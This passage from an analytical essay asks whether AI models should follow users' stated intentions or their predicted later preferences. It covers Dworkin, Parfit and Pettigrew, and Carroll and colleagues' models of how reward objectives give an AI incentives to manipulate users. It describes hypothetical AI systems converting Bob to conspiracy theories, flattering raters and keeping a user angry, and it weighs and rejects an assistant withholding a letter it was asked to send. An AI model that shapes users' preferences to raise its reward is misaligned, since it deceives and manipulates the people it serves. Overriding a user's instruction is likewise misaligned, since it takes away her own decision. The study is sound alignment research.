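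As for the third premise, an assistant has to use judgement to carry out any instruction. It must decide whether the letter goes to her manager or to the personnel department, and whether she meant to leave in the joke about the coffee machine. But if the assistant holds back the letter because it predicts she will regret sending it, it is deciding for her rather than working out what she has decided. Dworkin makes a similar distinction about patients who can no longer choose. A patient who left an instruction for the circumstances has a right to have others follow it. If relatives argue only that a certain choice would have suited his character, they may be right about him, but they are making the decision themselves. An assistant that holds back the letter is in the relatives' position, with less excuse, because it can still ask her.

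### The case for the later preference

The argument for the opposite rule also has three premises.

1. The later self is the one who lives with the result.
2. The request is evidence of what that self will want.
3. Where better evidence exists, an assistant should use it.

If these are right, the assistant should act on its best estimate of what she will want when the results arrive.

The woman's Friday mood will last a few hours, but she will live without the job for months or years. If Gilbert and Wilson are right that wanting is a prediction of liking, her request is a forecast, and it seems odd to rely on it when a better one is available. People already choose for others by predicting what they will like. Someone who buys a friend a present this way may do better than if he bought the first thing she mentioned.

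But this treats a request as only a sign of what matters, just as the evidentiary view treats decisions in general. That is plausible for the 6 a.m. flight, but not if the woman is resigning over the false accounts.

Even when a request rests on a forecast, there may be no single later preference to predict. Sunstein imagines Mary, who would be equally content with a cheap or an expensive health plan if her employer enrolled her in it automatically. An assistant could not choose between the plans by predicting which she would prefer afterwards, because she would be content with whichever it chose.

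Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but waiting three months would remove that risk. If she conceives now, she will also come to love that particular child and be glad she didn't have a different one, but that is a bad reason not to wait. Pettigrew credits the point to the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, who calls this "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. Since it can fail when people use it to justify their own choices, an assistant should be wary of using it to justify choices it makes for them. An AI that can influence a person's later preferences also has an incentive to produce ones that are easy to satisfy.

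The assistant may also forecast badly, as healthy people did when they predicted life on dialysis and students did when they bid for mugs on behalf of clients. It can use records of how other people fared, but these give only probabilities. If 60 percent of people who resign after a week like hers regret it by June, an assistant that blocks every such letter is wrong 40 percent of the time. Nobody would learn which cases those were, because people who were stopped from resigning cannot know whether they would have regretted it.

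After three more months in the job, she might even be content, no longer minding her manager and grateful that the letter was never sent. Her contentment should not be dismissed as unreal, any more than the dialysis patients' should. But she might have adapted to leaving too, so her contentment is weak evidence that the assistant was right. Sunstein recognises the problem and quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that a preference formed by adapting to one's circumstances can be good for a person from the standpoint of one time and bad from the standpoint of another. If so, examining the woman's feelings in June could not show whether the assistant had done well by her on Friday.

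### Ulysses

Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he begs, and the crew keeps rowing.

Ulysses tied to the mast is the standard example of an earlier intention that should prevail, but it doesn't help much in choosing between following a person's stated intentions and following their later preferences. Before he hears the Sirens, he wants to stay tied, and once the ship is safe, he is glad that his crew did not release him. The crew should therefore keep rowing under either rule. He would drown if they instead obeyed his most recent instruction.

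Ulysses also correctly predicts how the song will affect him, which is why he has himself tied to the mast. O'Donoghue and Rabin would call him sophisticated, and his case is about self-control rather than affective forecasting.

Dworkin describes a version with higher stakes. A Jehovah's Witness signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one, tying himself, like Ulysses, to "the mast of his faith". After an accident he needs blood and pleads for it. If he is still competent, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. If the accident has left him temporarily deranged, Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. The doctors predict regret in both cases, so Dworkin's answer depends on whether the man was competent when he changed his mind, not on their prediction.

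*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She is competent, so Dworkin's reasoning suggests that the assistant should place the order. Applied strictly, though, that reasoning would mean an assistant could never help anyone keep a resolution. Alice can also order the food herself, so an assistant that refuses withdraws only its own help, while a doctor who withholds blood may leave the patient with no other way to get it. Refusing Alice therefore seems acceptable when she has explicitly asked for it and it does her little harm, provided she can still cancel the arrangement, perhaps after a day's delay.

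The number of people who want such arrangements is uncertain. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 percent agreed, most of them only "somewhat". In a reply with the same title, the economist Sugden (2017) objects that the question set a very low bar and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He prefers to count how often people use tools that restrict them. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that let gamblers lock themselves out, which they used on about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. That is a lot of gamblers, but an assistant would usually be wrong to assume that someone wants restraint when she hasn't asked for it.

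### The Russian nobleman

Parfit's young nobleman signs away his future estates and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke the gift. Unlike Ulysses, he does not later endorse the restriction. At fifty he is competent and calm, and he wants the land back. His stated intention conflicts with his later preference, and his wife has to choose between them.

Better forecasting would not help her, since he already foresaw the change when he asked for the promise. In Parfit's example, he also asks her to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. She may therefore feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

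The idea is less strange on Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit (1973) distinguished continuity, an unbroken chain of memories and other psychological links, from connectedness, the number and strength of the direct links between two points in a life. Connectedness comes in degrees, so the man of fifty may be only weakly connected to the young man to whom his wife made the promise. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, replies that even if Parfit is right about the metaphysics, people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent over time. That makes it harder for the young man to justify treating his older self as a stranger whose plans he may obstruct.

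Many readers will want the wife to keep her word, but she made a promise, and the peasants have a great deal to gain from it. Suppose her husband had made her promise never to let him leave the village, because at twenty-five he loved the countryside. If he wanted to move to Moscow at fifty, few people would think she should stop him, although he had been just as sincere and accurate about his future. So a stated intention can outweigh a later preference that contains no mistake, but only with support from a promise or from what is at stake for others. Most requests to an assistant have neither.

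### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

Some people use an advance directive, a document that tells doctors what to do if the patient can no longer decide, to refuse life-prolonging treatment if they develop dementia. Suppose a woman who identifies strongly with her intellect signs such a directive at sixty. At seventy-five she has dementia and recognises nobody, but she enjoys music and the garden. She then catches pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

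Dworkin would follow the directive. Under his principle of precedent autonomy, a competent person's decisions about her later treatment stand even if they contradict what she wants when the time comes, as long as she didn't change her mind while still competent. He accepts that this has "austere consequences". Even if she pleads to live, her right to autonomy requires the doctors to withhold treatment, although he allows that they may have other good reasons to treat her.

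Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, has opposed this view since 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, she first argued that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future, so serving interests the patient no longer has is pointless. Dworkin answered in a 1993 book by distinguishing experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests in having what one values come about. Experiential interests end with the experience, but critical interests can outlast a person's awareness of them, as when friends look after a dead sailor's boat for his sake.

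In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) draws on affective forecasting to argue that the mistakes healthy people make when predicting life with an illness could also distort directives about dementia. She wants people to learn what life with dementia is like before they sign a directive, and she wants limits on directives because even well-informed people predict badly.

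The dialysis studies support Dresser, although dementia is a different illness and the patients who adapt to it cannot easily describe the change. But whether the studies apply depends on why the woman signed her directive. If she expected to be frightened and miserable, and she is cheerful, the directive rested on a wrong forecast, and a correct one would probably have changed it. If she signed because she thought living without her intellect would be degrading however pleasant it was, her forecast was not wrong. Dworkin's argument is mainly about this second reason. Dresser has to answer it with her moral argument that doctors owe protection to the vulnerable patient in front of them and should not end a life the patient still enjoys.

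Other philosophers base a compromise on what the patient can still do. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that a person in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still value things, such as her family, even if she is too confused to act on those values. On this view, her present values count, and her caregivers should help her act on them. Jaworska also doubts that a few years of dementia can do much damage to the story of a long and successful life, but thinks survival matters a great deal to a patient who is enjoying herself.

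The dispute offers limited guidance about the resignation, because the woman who resigns will still be competent in June and able to speak for herself. Dworkin, the leading defender of earlier decisions, regards a competent person's change of mind as a fresh use of her autonomy. On his view, if she tells the assistant on Sunday not to send the letter, her instruction from Friday lapses.

### Weighing earlier and later selves

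Temporal neutrality is the view that the timing of a benefit or harm should not in itself affect how much it counts. Henry Sidgwick defended it in the nineteenth century, and Thomas Nagel in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Nagel argued that if someone is going to have a reason to do something, she already has a reason to prepare for it. For example, a person who will be in Italy in six weeks has a reason to learn some Italian now.

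This works well for feelings. A month of worry about money is as bad in May as it would be today, and on Friday night the woman should count it in full. It gives less guidance when her values change. Bricker points out in *Prudence*, a paper that takes up Nagel's view, that people's values keep changing, so what someone considers good at one time may conflict radically with what she considers good at another. If neutrality meant giving equal weight to every desire a person ever has, a woman choosing a career would have to give her wish at age six to be a mermaid as much weight as her present desires.

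Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she stays single. He argues that she should compare only how she would rate each life while living it. Suppose that if she married she would rate marriage at 3 and single life at 5, and that if she stayed single she would rate single life at 6 and marriage at 8. She should compare 3 with 6 and stay single, although she will always think that marriage would have been better.

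Someone who regrets a choice compares the life she has with one she doesn't have. On Bykvist's view, her attitude toward the life she doesn't have should be ignored. If he is right, an assistant can't show that resigning is bad for a woman just by making a good prediction that she will wish she had stayed. It would have to predict how she would feel about each life while living it. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist also warns that preferences which shift with the choice may not provide a stable standard of well-being at all.

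In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The self who is choosing has to act for all of them, so present preferences count alongside later ones. To evaluate a possible outcome, the chooser weights the value that each of her selves in that outcome would give it, then adds up the results. Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* illustrates this with two people deciding whether to adopt a child.

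| | Value given to a child-free life | Value given to a parent's life |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Neither person's values change if they stay child-free, so that life is worth 12 to Happy Parent and 120 to Unhappy Parent whatever the weights. If the present self has a weight of 3/4 and the future self 1/4, parenthood is worth 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38 to Happy Parent, who should adopt despite preferring not to now. Parenthood is worth 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99 to Unhappy Parent, who should stay child-free because 99 is less than 120, although both the present self and the future parent would rank parenthood higher. Checking that someone favours a choice beforehand and will favour it afterwards is therefore not enough to show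 that they should make it.

Bykvist's rule gives the same answers, since 128 is more than 12 and 12 is less than 120. The answers also hold for most weights because the values differ so much. Happy Parent should adopt unless the present self gets more than about 97 percent of the weight, and Unhappy Parent should stay child-free unless the present self gets more than about 93 percent. But this depends on the numbers meaning the same thing to both selves. If parents tend to use higher numbers for everything, the 128 is inflated. The dialysis researchers faced the same problem with their patients' ratings.

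Pettigrew thinks a person must normally give each of her selves some weight, and more to those the decision affects disproportionately. She may give less to a self she can't identify with, and none to one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. The young nobleman could therefore ignore his fifty-year-old self without error. Within these limits a person chooses her own weights, though Pettigrew admits that many people have never done so. If an assistant did the calculation for the woman without consulting her, it would be choosing the weights for her, and perhaps the answer too. His theory is about how people should choose for themselves, so it is a better guide to what the assistant should ask her than to what it should do on her behalf.

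### What people would want if they made no mistakes

Thaler and Sunstein's test for a nudge is whether it makes people better off, "as judged by themselves". The test is ambiguous in the same way as intent alignment, because people may judge differently before and after the nudge. Sunstein says this does not matter in many cases. A man with heart disease who wants to take his pills but forgets them would welcome a text reminder both before and after getting it. The same is true of a student who wishes she drank less and is offered help.

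Sunstein concedes that cases like Mary's are harder, because what people prefer depends on how the choice is presented. He thinks planners must then consider directly what is good for people, or look at what well-informed people usually choose. He still finds the test useful because it excludes some options, such as a plan that Mary would have hated.

Sugden thinks that Sunstein's difficulty is more fundamental. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas is unsure about an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it, and is happy with his decision either way. Sugden adds that Thomas might agree to the operation, then read a medical website with the opposite emphasis just before surgery and wish he had refused. Thomas's judgement changes with the context, so it cannot determine which context is the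 right one for judging.

The usual solution is to ask what Thomas would want if he had all the information and made no errors of reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. Without his psychology, Thomas may have no view about the operation. Defenders of purification reply that they are not committed to an inner agent. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, takes the criticism seriously and asks whether economists can measure welfare at all without imposing their own view of what is good for people.

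The criticism also applies to an assistant that says it is serving what its principal "really" wants. To some extent it also applies to the test for mistakes, which asks whether a correct forecast would have changed the woman's request. That test corrects only one of her beliefs, so it does not need to assume a hidden rational self. But her answer could still depend on whether the assistant says that one in four people like her find no work by summer or that three in four find work. If so, there may be no fact about whether her request was a mistake.

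### Following the intention and speaking about the regret

The arguments for the two rules are easier to reconcile than the rules themselves. Arguments for following the stated intention are mostly about who should decide, while arguments for following the later preference are mostly about what a good decision should consider. An assistant can leave the decision to the woman and still tell her what it knows about June.

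On this middle position, the assistant follows the stated intention, interprets it in light of its purpose, and treats a forecast of regret as a reason to speak or ask, but not to override the person. If the man had asked only for a flight that got him home in time for a good afternoon with his children, the assistant could have chosen the 9 a.m. one, because his request would have left the choice of flight open. Since he named the 6 a.m. flight, the assistant should remind him of the last four Sundays and book whichever flight he then chooses. It should tell the woman once, and briefly, that firms in her field have stopped hiring or that she drafted a similar letter in March and was glad not to have sent it. It should then send the letter if she still wants it sent.

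The main reason for an assistant to voice its forecast but not act on it is that its errors then do less harm. A mistaken warning takes a minute of the user's time, but if the assistant holds back her letter because of a mistaken forecast, she may lose a decision that was hers to make, and neither of them may ever find out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues provide some further support, arguing that an assistant with a broad remit should aim at the ideal of a good assistant instead of trying to match its principal's preferences, partly because those preferences change. A good human assistant would probably mention the hiring freeze and then post the letter. Carroll and colleagues compare eight formal objectives for an AI whose principal's preferences can change, and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. They still hope for an acceptable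 compromise, because people manage to help one another without a theory of how to do it.

One of the position's weak points is that "purpose" can mean almost anything. If the assistant decides that the woman's purpose is to be happy, it can rewrite any instruction she gives. The purpose has to be one she has stated or would readily recognise, and specific enough that an instruction could fail to serve it.

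Speaking can also do harm. Thomas's doctor never overrode him, but still settled the matter by choosing what to stress. An assistant that knows the woman well could talk her out of resigning more reliably than it could block the letter without her noticing. The middle position therefore needs a rule for how the assistant speaks, such as giving the evidence on both sides and not raising the subject again after she has answered. Even then, Sugden's point implies that no wording is perfectly neutral.

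Some people will also hear the warning, go ahead and suffer for it. Leaving the decision to them means accepting this, which seems reasonable when the result is a bad flight or a bad job. It is harder to accept when someone in a manic episode asks an assistant to give away her savings. Dworkin's distinction allows an exception here because her capacity to run her own life is in doubt, whether or not anyone has forecast her regret. But an assistant may struggle to tell mania from enthusiasm in a few lines of text, and if it uses the exception freely, the middle position becomes the later-preference rule again.

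Asking works only when the person can answer, so it doesn't help the patient with dementia. The answer also depends on when the assistant asks. If it asks the woman on Friday night, she is still angry and will probably say yes. If it asks on Monday morning, she is calmer, but she may also be losing her nerve over something she decided sensibly in January. The assistant's choice of when to ask therefore partly determines which state of mind she decides in. She can settle this herself by telling it on Friday to check with her on Sunday or not to ask again, but most people giving an instruction in anger won't think to do either.

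## What an AI is rewarded for under each target

An assistant that chooses when to ask the woman about her resignation already influences her answer a little, and between Friday and June it could influence her a great deal. Suppose its developers train it on a score of how satisfied users say they are, months later, with what it did. It can earn a high score by giving good advice about letters like hers, or by sending every letter and spending the spring reminding people how bad the old job was. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so if reassurance does that more reliably than good judgement, the assistant will learn to reassure.

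"Serve the later preference" therefore has two meanings. If the AI does not affect what she will want in June, it can do well only by predicting her preference and acting on the prediction. If it does, it can also do well by bringing about a preference that is easy to satisfy. A friend could do the same, but the AI, unlike the friend, has been selected from thousands of slightly different versions according to how pleased people were with its advice.

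### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll and colleagues analyse this problem by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that learns from rewards. In the standard model, at each step t the system is in a state s_t and takes an action a_t, which earns a reward R(s_t, a_t) and leads to the next state. The reward function R never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a second state, θ, which covers anything about the person the AI is working for that affects how she judges its actions, including her beliefs, tastes and emotions. R_θ(s, a) is the score she would give action a in state s if she were in condition θ. The AI's actions can change θ as well as s.

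The woman has one θ on Friday night and another in June, and she may rate sending the letter very differently at those two times. Her ratings are whatever the best available method would learn from her at the time, so they include her mistakes.

Before training an AI, someone has to decide which scores to add up. For a run from step 0 to step H − 1, there are three obvious choices.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | In words |
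|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t), with θ = θ_0 | The person as she was at the start marks every step, even after she has changed |
| Real-time reward | Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t), with θ = θ_t | The person as she is at each step marks that step |
| Final reward | Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t), with θ = θ_H | The person as she is at the end marks every step, including the ones that changed her |

The initial objective comes closest to following a stated intention, and the final objective comes closest to serving a later preference. The real-time objective resembles experienced utility, except that it adds up how she rates the AI's actions instead of how she feels.

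Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every way of maximising it makes θ develop differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. The AI need not intend the change or even represent it.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step an AI can show him some, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him as his ordinary self or returns him to it. Ordinary Bob assigns a reward of −100 to being shown conspiracy theories and 10 to being left alone. Bob the believer assigns 100 to being shown them and −100 to being left alone.

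The table compares doing nothing throughout with showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step. Doing nothing earns the same reward under all three objectives because Bob never changes.

| Steps in the run | Do nothing | Show them: initial reward | Show them: real-time reward | Show them: final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | −300 | 100 | 300 |
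| 10 | 100 | −1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

Under real-time reward, the AI loses 100 at the first step for influencing Bob and gains 100 at every later step, so influencing him increases its total reward in any run of three steps or more. Under final reward, influencing him increases its reward even in a run of one step, because Bob gives the score after he has become a believer, and the objection he would have made at the start doesn't count.

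One objection is that the numbers were chosen to produce this result. If Bob really hated the idea of becoming a believer, he would rate it −100,000, and the real-time objective would not reward converting him. But if ordinary Bob can raise the size of his rating to change the result, believer Bob can do the same, and neither has a limit. Another reply is to accept the result and say that believer Bob is better off, but this assumes that 100 from one Bob and −100 from the other are on the same scale, which is the assumption that caused trouble with the dialysis ratings.

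Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the real-time objective favours something the person never wants. In her usual condition, she rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. Once influenced, she rates them 25 and 20, so she still prefers to be left alone. An AI that leaves her alone for all ten steps earns 50, while one that influences her for nine steps and leaves her alone at the last earns 185.

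### Derek and the poetry

Under the initial objective, the AI leaves Bob alone, but the objective gives a bad result for Derek, an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy, but he never gets started. His AI can motivate him, but if it does, he will find that he hates a poet's life.

The initial objective scores every step by the ambitious Derek's preferences, so the AI should turn him into a poet and keep him one for the whole run. As a poet, Derek rates each of those steps −10. The AI would get the same reward for encouraging him however low his ratings were, even at −1,000 per step.

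One defense of the AI is that Derek said he wanted this even if it made him less happy, much as the woman who won't sign false accounts accepts a worse year. But people who pursue an ambition can normally give it up when they have had enough, and the initial objective gives no weight to Derek's wish to stop.

An AI trained on real-time reward would leave Derek alone. Final reward produces the oddest behaviour of the three. The AI encourages him until the last step and then stops, because once he gives up poetry he goes back to admiring poets and rates the whole period highly. If the rating comes at a known time, an AI can get more reward by shaping what Derek values at that moment than by treating him well beforehand.

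### Lock-in

Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns his preferences. The AI then does best under the initial objective by showing him conspiracy theories at every step. If he drifts back to his ordinary self, it does best by making him a believer again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A more ordinary example is a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie likes to hear while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then encourages those patterns even though he would have come to question them.

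Periodically relearning the person's preferences may not help. If asked what he wants, Bob the believer will ask for more of the same.

So the initial objective is a poor version of following a stated intention. If the woman tells her assistant on Sunday not to send the letter, an assistant that follows her instructions doesn't send it, but one that maximises her Friday night marks has a reason to send it anyway. It also has a reason to keep her angry all weekend so that she never gives that instruction.

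*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added confidence, and learn from the result, until a whole population is locked into beliefs that may be false. Its evidence from real use is a series of sudden and lasting drops in diversity after releases of new GPT versions. These drops fit the hypothesis but could have other causes, since a release also changes how the model behaves and probably who uses it. Lock-in of this kind would not require a developer to choose the initial objective. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that a personalised assistant targets the preferences it currently infers, and so doesn't allow for later changes in the user or in society.

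### How current training methods compare

Carroll and colleagues loosely match the three objectives to existing methods. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over a whole period of use resemble real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Learning a person's preferences first and then training a system to satisfy them over long simulated conversations is close to initial reward. Most chatbots learn from raters who compare finished answers. This resembles final reward, with the rater in Bob's place, because she judges an answer after it has already affected her. An answer can therefore score higher by flattering her, sounding authoritative or leaving out what would count against it.

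These matches depend on assumptions, such as every rater starting each comparison in the same frame of mind. If these assumptions fail, training mixes ratings from many people in many conditions, which is harder to analyse and no more likely to strike the right balance between them.

One possible remedy is to train on shorter runs. In a run of two steps, influencing Bob doesn't increase real-time reward. But short runs still reward influence that works immediately, such as clickbait. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system trained on longer runs learns to avoid it, which was one reason YouTube tried them. Longer runs, however, can encourage other kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which a person can move from one condition to another but not back. Real-time reward always favours influence in a long enough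 run if the person's average mark after the change can be higher than any average available without it.

A system can also be less short-sighted than it looks. If it chooses each video by predicting the length of the whole viewing session, and its developers keep retraining it on the results, its choices should approach those of a long-run system.

### The same numbers, a different story

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what an AI would do under each if Bob starts as his ordinary self and Derek starts as an ambitious man who hasn't begun writing.

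| Objective | Whose marks count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influences him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have developed without the AI | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
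| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the AI doesn't alter how he develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

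Diana's case is a problem for the two objectives that leave both men alone, which look best when we consider only the men. She is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When she is tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. When she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates nudges 100 and being left alone −100, even for times when she will be tired and won't want to be nudged. Her ratings match Bob's, so every objective treats her as it treats Bob. But many people who would protect Bob would want the trainer to nudge Diana.

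If both intuitions are right, no formula based only on the marks can handle both cases correctly. The cases must differ in something the model leaves out, perhaps that Bob acquires false beliefs while Diana only gets off the sofa. Developers could add that information, but they would first have to decide that it matters.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that when people change a moral judgement after being asked again, the right target depends on why they changed it. A system should follow a legitimate change, such as one that comes from further thought, and could treat random variation as noise. This is sensible, but a developer would have to sort changes by cause, which even a patient researcher can struggle to do for a single person.

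### Preferences corrected for bias

The economists in the previous section hoped to serve the preferences people would have if they made no mistakes. This target is privileged reward in the table. The AI treats one condition, θ*, as the one in which the person judges correctly, and uses the person's marks from that condition throughout. Carroll and colleagues do not object to this if the choice of θ* leads to good behaviour. But choosing θ* already settles the question that the objective was supposed to answer. Calling the energetic Diana unbiased and the tired one biased is a decision about how she should live, and somebody has to make it before training starts.

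A developer might hope to infer θ* from behaviour by working out where people go wrong, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an obstacle that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Any record of choices fits both a person who pursues sensible preferences with some errors and a person who consistently does the opposite of what she prefers. Favouring the simpler explanation doesn't separate them, so the developer has to supply assumptions about what people are like. Even with the right θ*, the AI would have an incentive to influence people. If ambitious Derek's preferences are the correct ones, the AI would still be rewarded for making him a miserable poet.

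Correcting only people's factual beliefs involves a smaller choice. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an AI could judge each step as the person would if she had accurate beliefs, so that it gains nothing by deceiving her. The test for mistakes applied to the woman's request is similar, since it asks what she would have wanted given a correct forecast. But the AI can affect how the forecast turns out. If it predicts that she will be glad by June and then spends three months encouraging her to be glad, that encouragement can make the forecast correct.

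### Acting only where every version agrees

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between versions of a person. It allows an AI to follow a policy only if the person, in every condition she could reach, would expect the policy to serve her at least as well as the AI doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues call such a policy unambiguously desirable. The AI then picks one of these policies such that none of the others is better for one version of her without being worse for another. The comparison with doing nothing comes from game theory, where a deal has to leave each party at least as well off as walking away.

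Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. After choosing either career, Taylor would prefer having chosen that one, but all versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst. The rule therefore permits the AI to encourage either career and doesn't favor one over the other.

In most cases, though, a single dissenting version is enough to block an action, so the rule permits less the more ways a person could turn out. Ordinary Bob blocks the conspiracy theories, but tired Diana blocks the nudges, and Derek the unhappy poet blocks any encouragement to write. In the woman's case, the assistant could not send the letter she has asked it to send if even one possible version of her in June wished she had stayed.

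The answer also depends on what counts as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare a policy with a world without the AI system. In that world, the woman might have posted the letter herself on Monday. If so, the assistant changes nothing by sending it, and the rule permits it. Researchers who study social media have the same difficulty, since they can compare a platform's recommendations with posts in chronological order, with random posts or with no platform at all.

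The rule can also permit too much. Carroll and colleagues present it as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test, which requires that people approve of a nudge both before and after it. But that test uses judgements that already weigh all of a person's selves, while the rule uses each self's own ratings. Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent ranks parenthood higher both before and after adopting, so an AI following the rule could encourage the adoption, although Pettigrew's calculation favoured not adopting.

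### Reflective endorsement

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the cautious rule would often recommend doing nothing, and argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing people anyway. They propose, in what they call a sketch, that an AI maximise an estimate of the person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit, reflective endorsement, requires that at a chosen time T the person, judging from her condition θ_T, is not too dissatisfied with how things went. Her dissatisfaction is high if by then she would prefer another course that was readily available.

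The condition is meant to allow actions that feel unpleasant at the time but that people later affirm, such as Diana's exercise. But it evaluates them by θ_T, the person's final preferences, as the final objective does, so an AI could again pass by changing those preferences. Bob is perfectly satisfied after ten steps of conspiracy theories, which make him a believer, and just as satisfied after ten steps in which the AI does nothing and he stays as he was. The condition accepts both outcomes, so the choice depends on the AI's estimate of his well-being, which it forms partly from feedback it has influenced.

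A limit on dissatisfaction is still safer than a target, because an AI gains nothing by reducing dissatisfaction further once it is within the limit, whereas under final reward more persuasion always earns more. But if the woman is heading for regret that would exceed the limit, the AI can stay within it either by improving the plan or by talking her out of the regret, and the limit alone doesn't favour improving the plan.

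Kanwal and Tran would combine it with other limits, two of which help here. One is epistemic integrity, which requires that factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences not grow on average. That would protect Bob if the theories are false, but it would not stop an assistant from reassuring the woman with true but selected reminders of her old manager.

Bounded influence restricts how far the AI may move a person's preferences from where they would be under some baseline policy. It caps both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps over all steps, so a lasting change counts toward the sum again at every step. If the AI shifts her preferences by one unit on the first of a hundred days and the shift lasts, it uses about 100 units of its allowance, but the same shift on the last day uses one. An AI could therefore leave her alone for 99 days and persuade her just before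 she gives her verdict. Requiring her endorsement over a longer window, an alternative that Kanwal and Tran mention, would make this harder. Someone would still have to choose the window, the caps and the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that such choices are partly moral.

Another approach is to judge how an AI tries to influence people, regardless of what they think afterwards. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well assistants support their users' agency, does this by deducting points. An assistant loses five points for directly pressuring a user to abandon a value she has stated, and three for subtler steering, such as raising counterarguments she didn't ask for. It gains nothing by changing her mind, so Bob's problem doesn't arise. But it loses seven points for failing to point out a factual error.

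For the woman, this would mean the assistant should correct her if she wrongly says that firms in her field are hiring, but should not argue if she says that freedom matters more to her than security. A forecast of regret falls somewhere between a factual claim and a statement of values. Reminding her that she drafted a similar letter in March and was glad not to have sent it tells her a fact, but it is also a counterargument she didn't ask for.

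## What training on immediate approval does to later approval

A company that trains an assistant cannot directly observe what people will want in three months. It has ratings, most of which people give within minutes of reading an answer, before they have acted on it.

Developers usually show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a separate program that gives each answer a score R, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). If A scores 1 point higher than B, the chance is 73 percent, and if A scores 3 points higher, it is 95 percent. The assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes adding other signals, such as whether answers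 are correct and safe and whether users press thumbs up or thumbs down.

An immediate rating is a user's judgement of an AI's help before she sees how things turn out, and a hindsight rating is her judgement afterwards. If she asks which television to buy, her immediate rating depends on her forecast of how the purchase will go.

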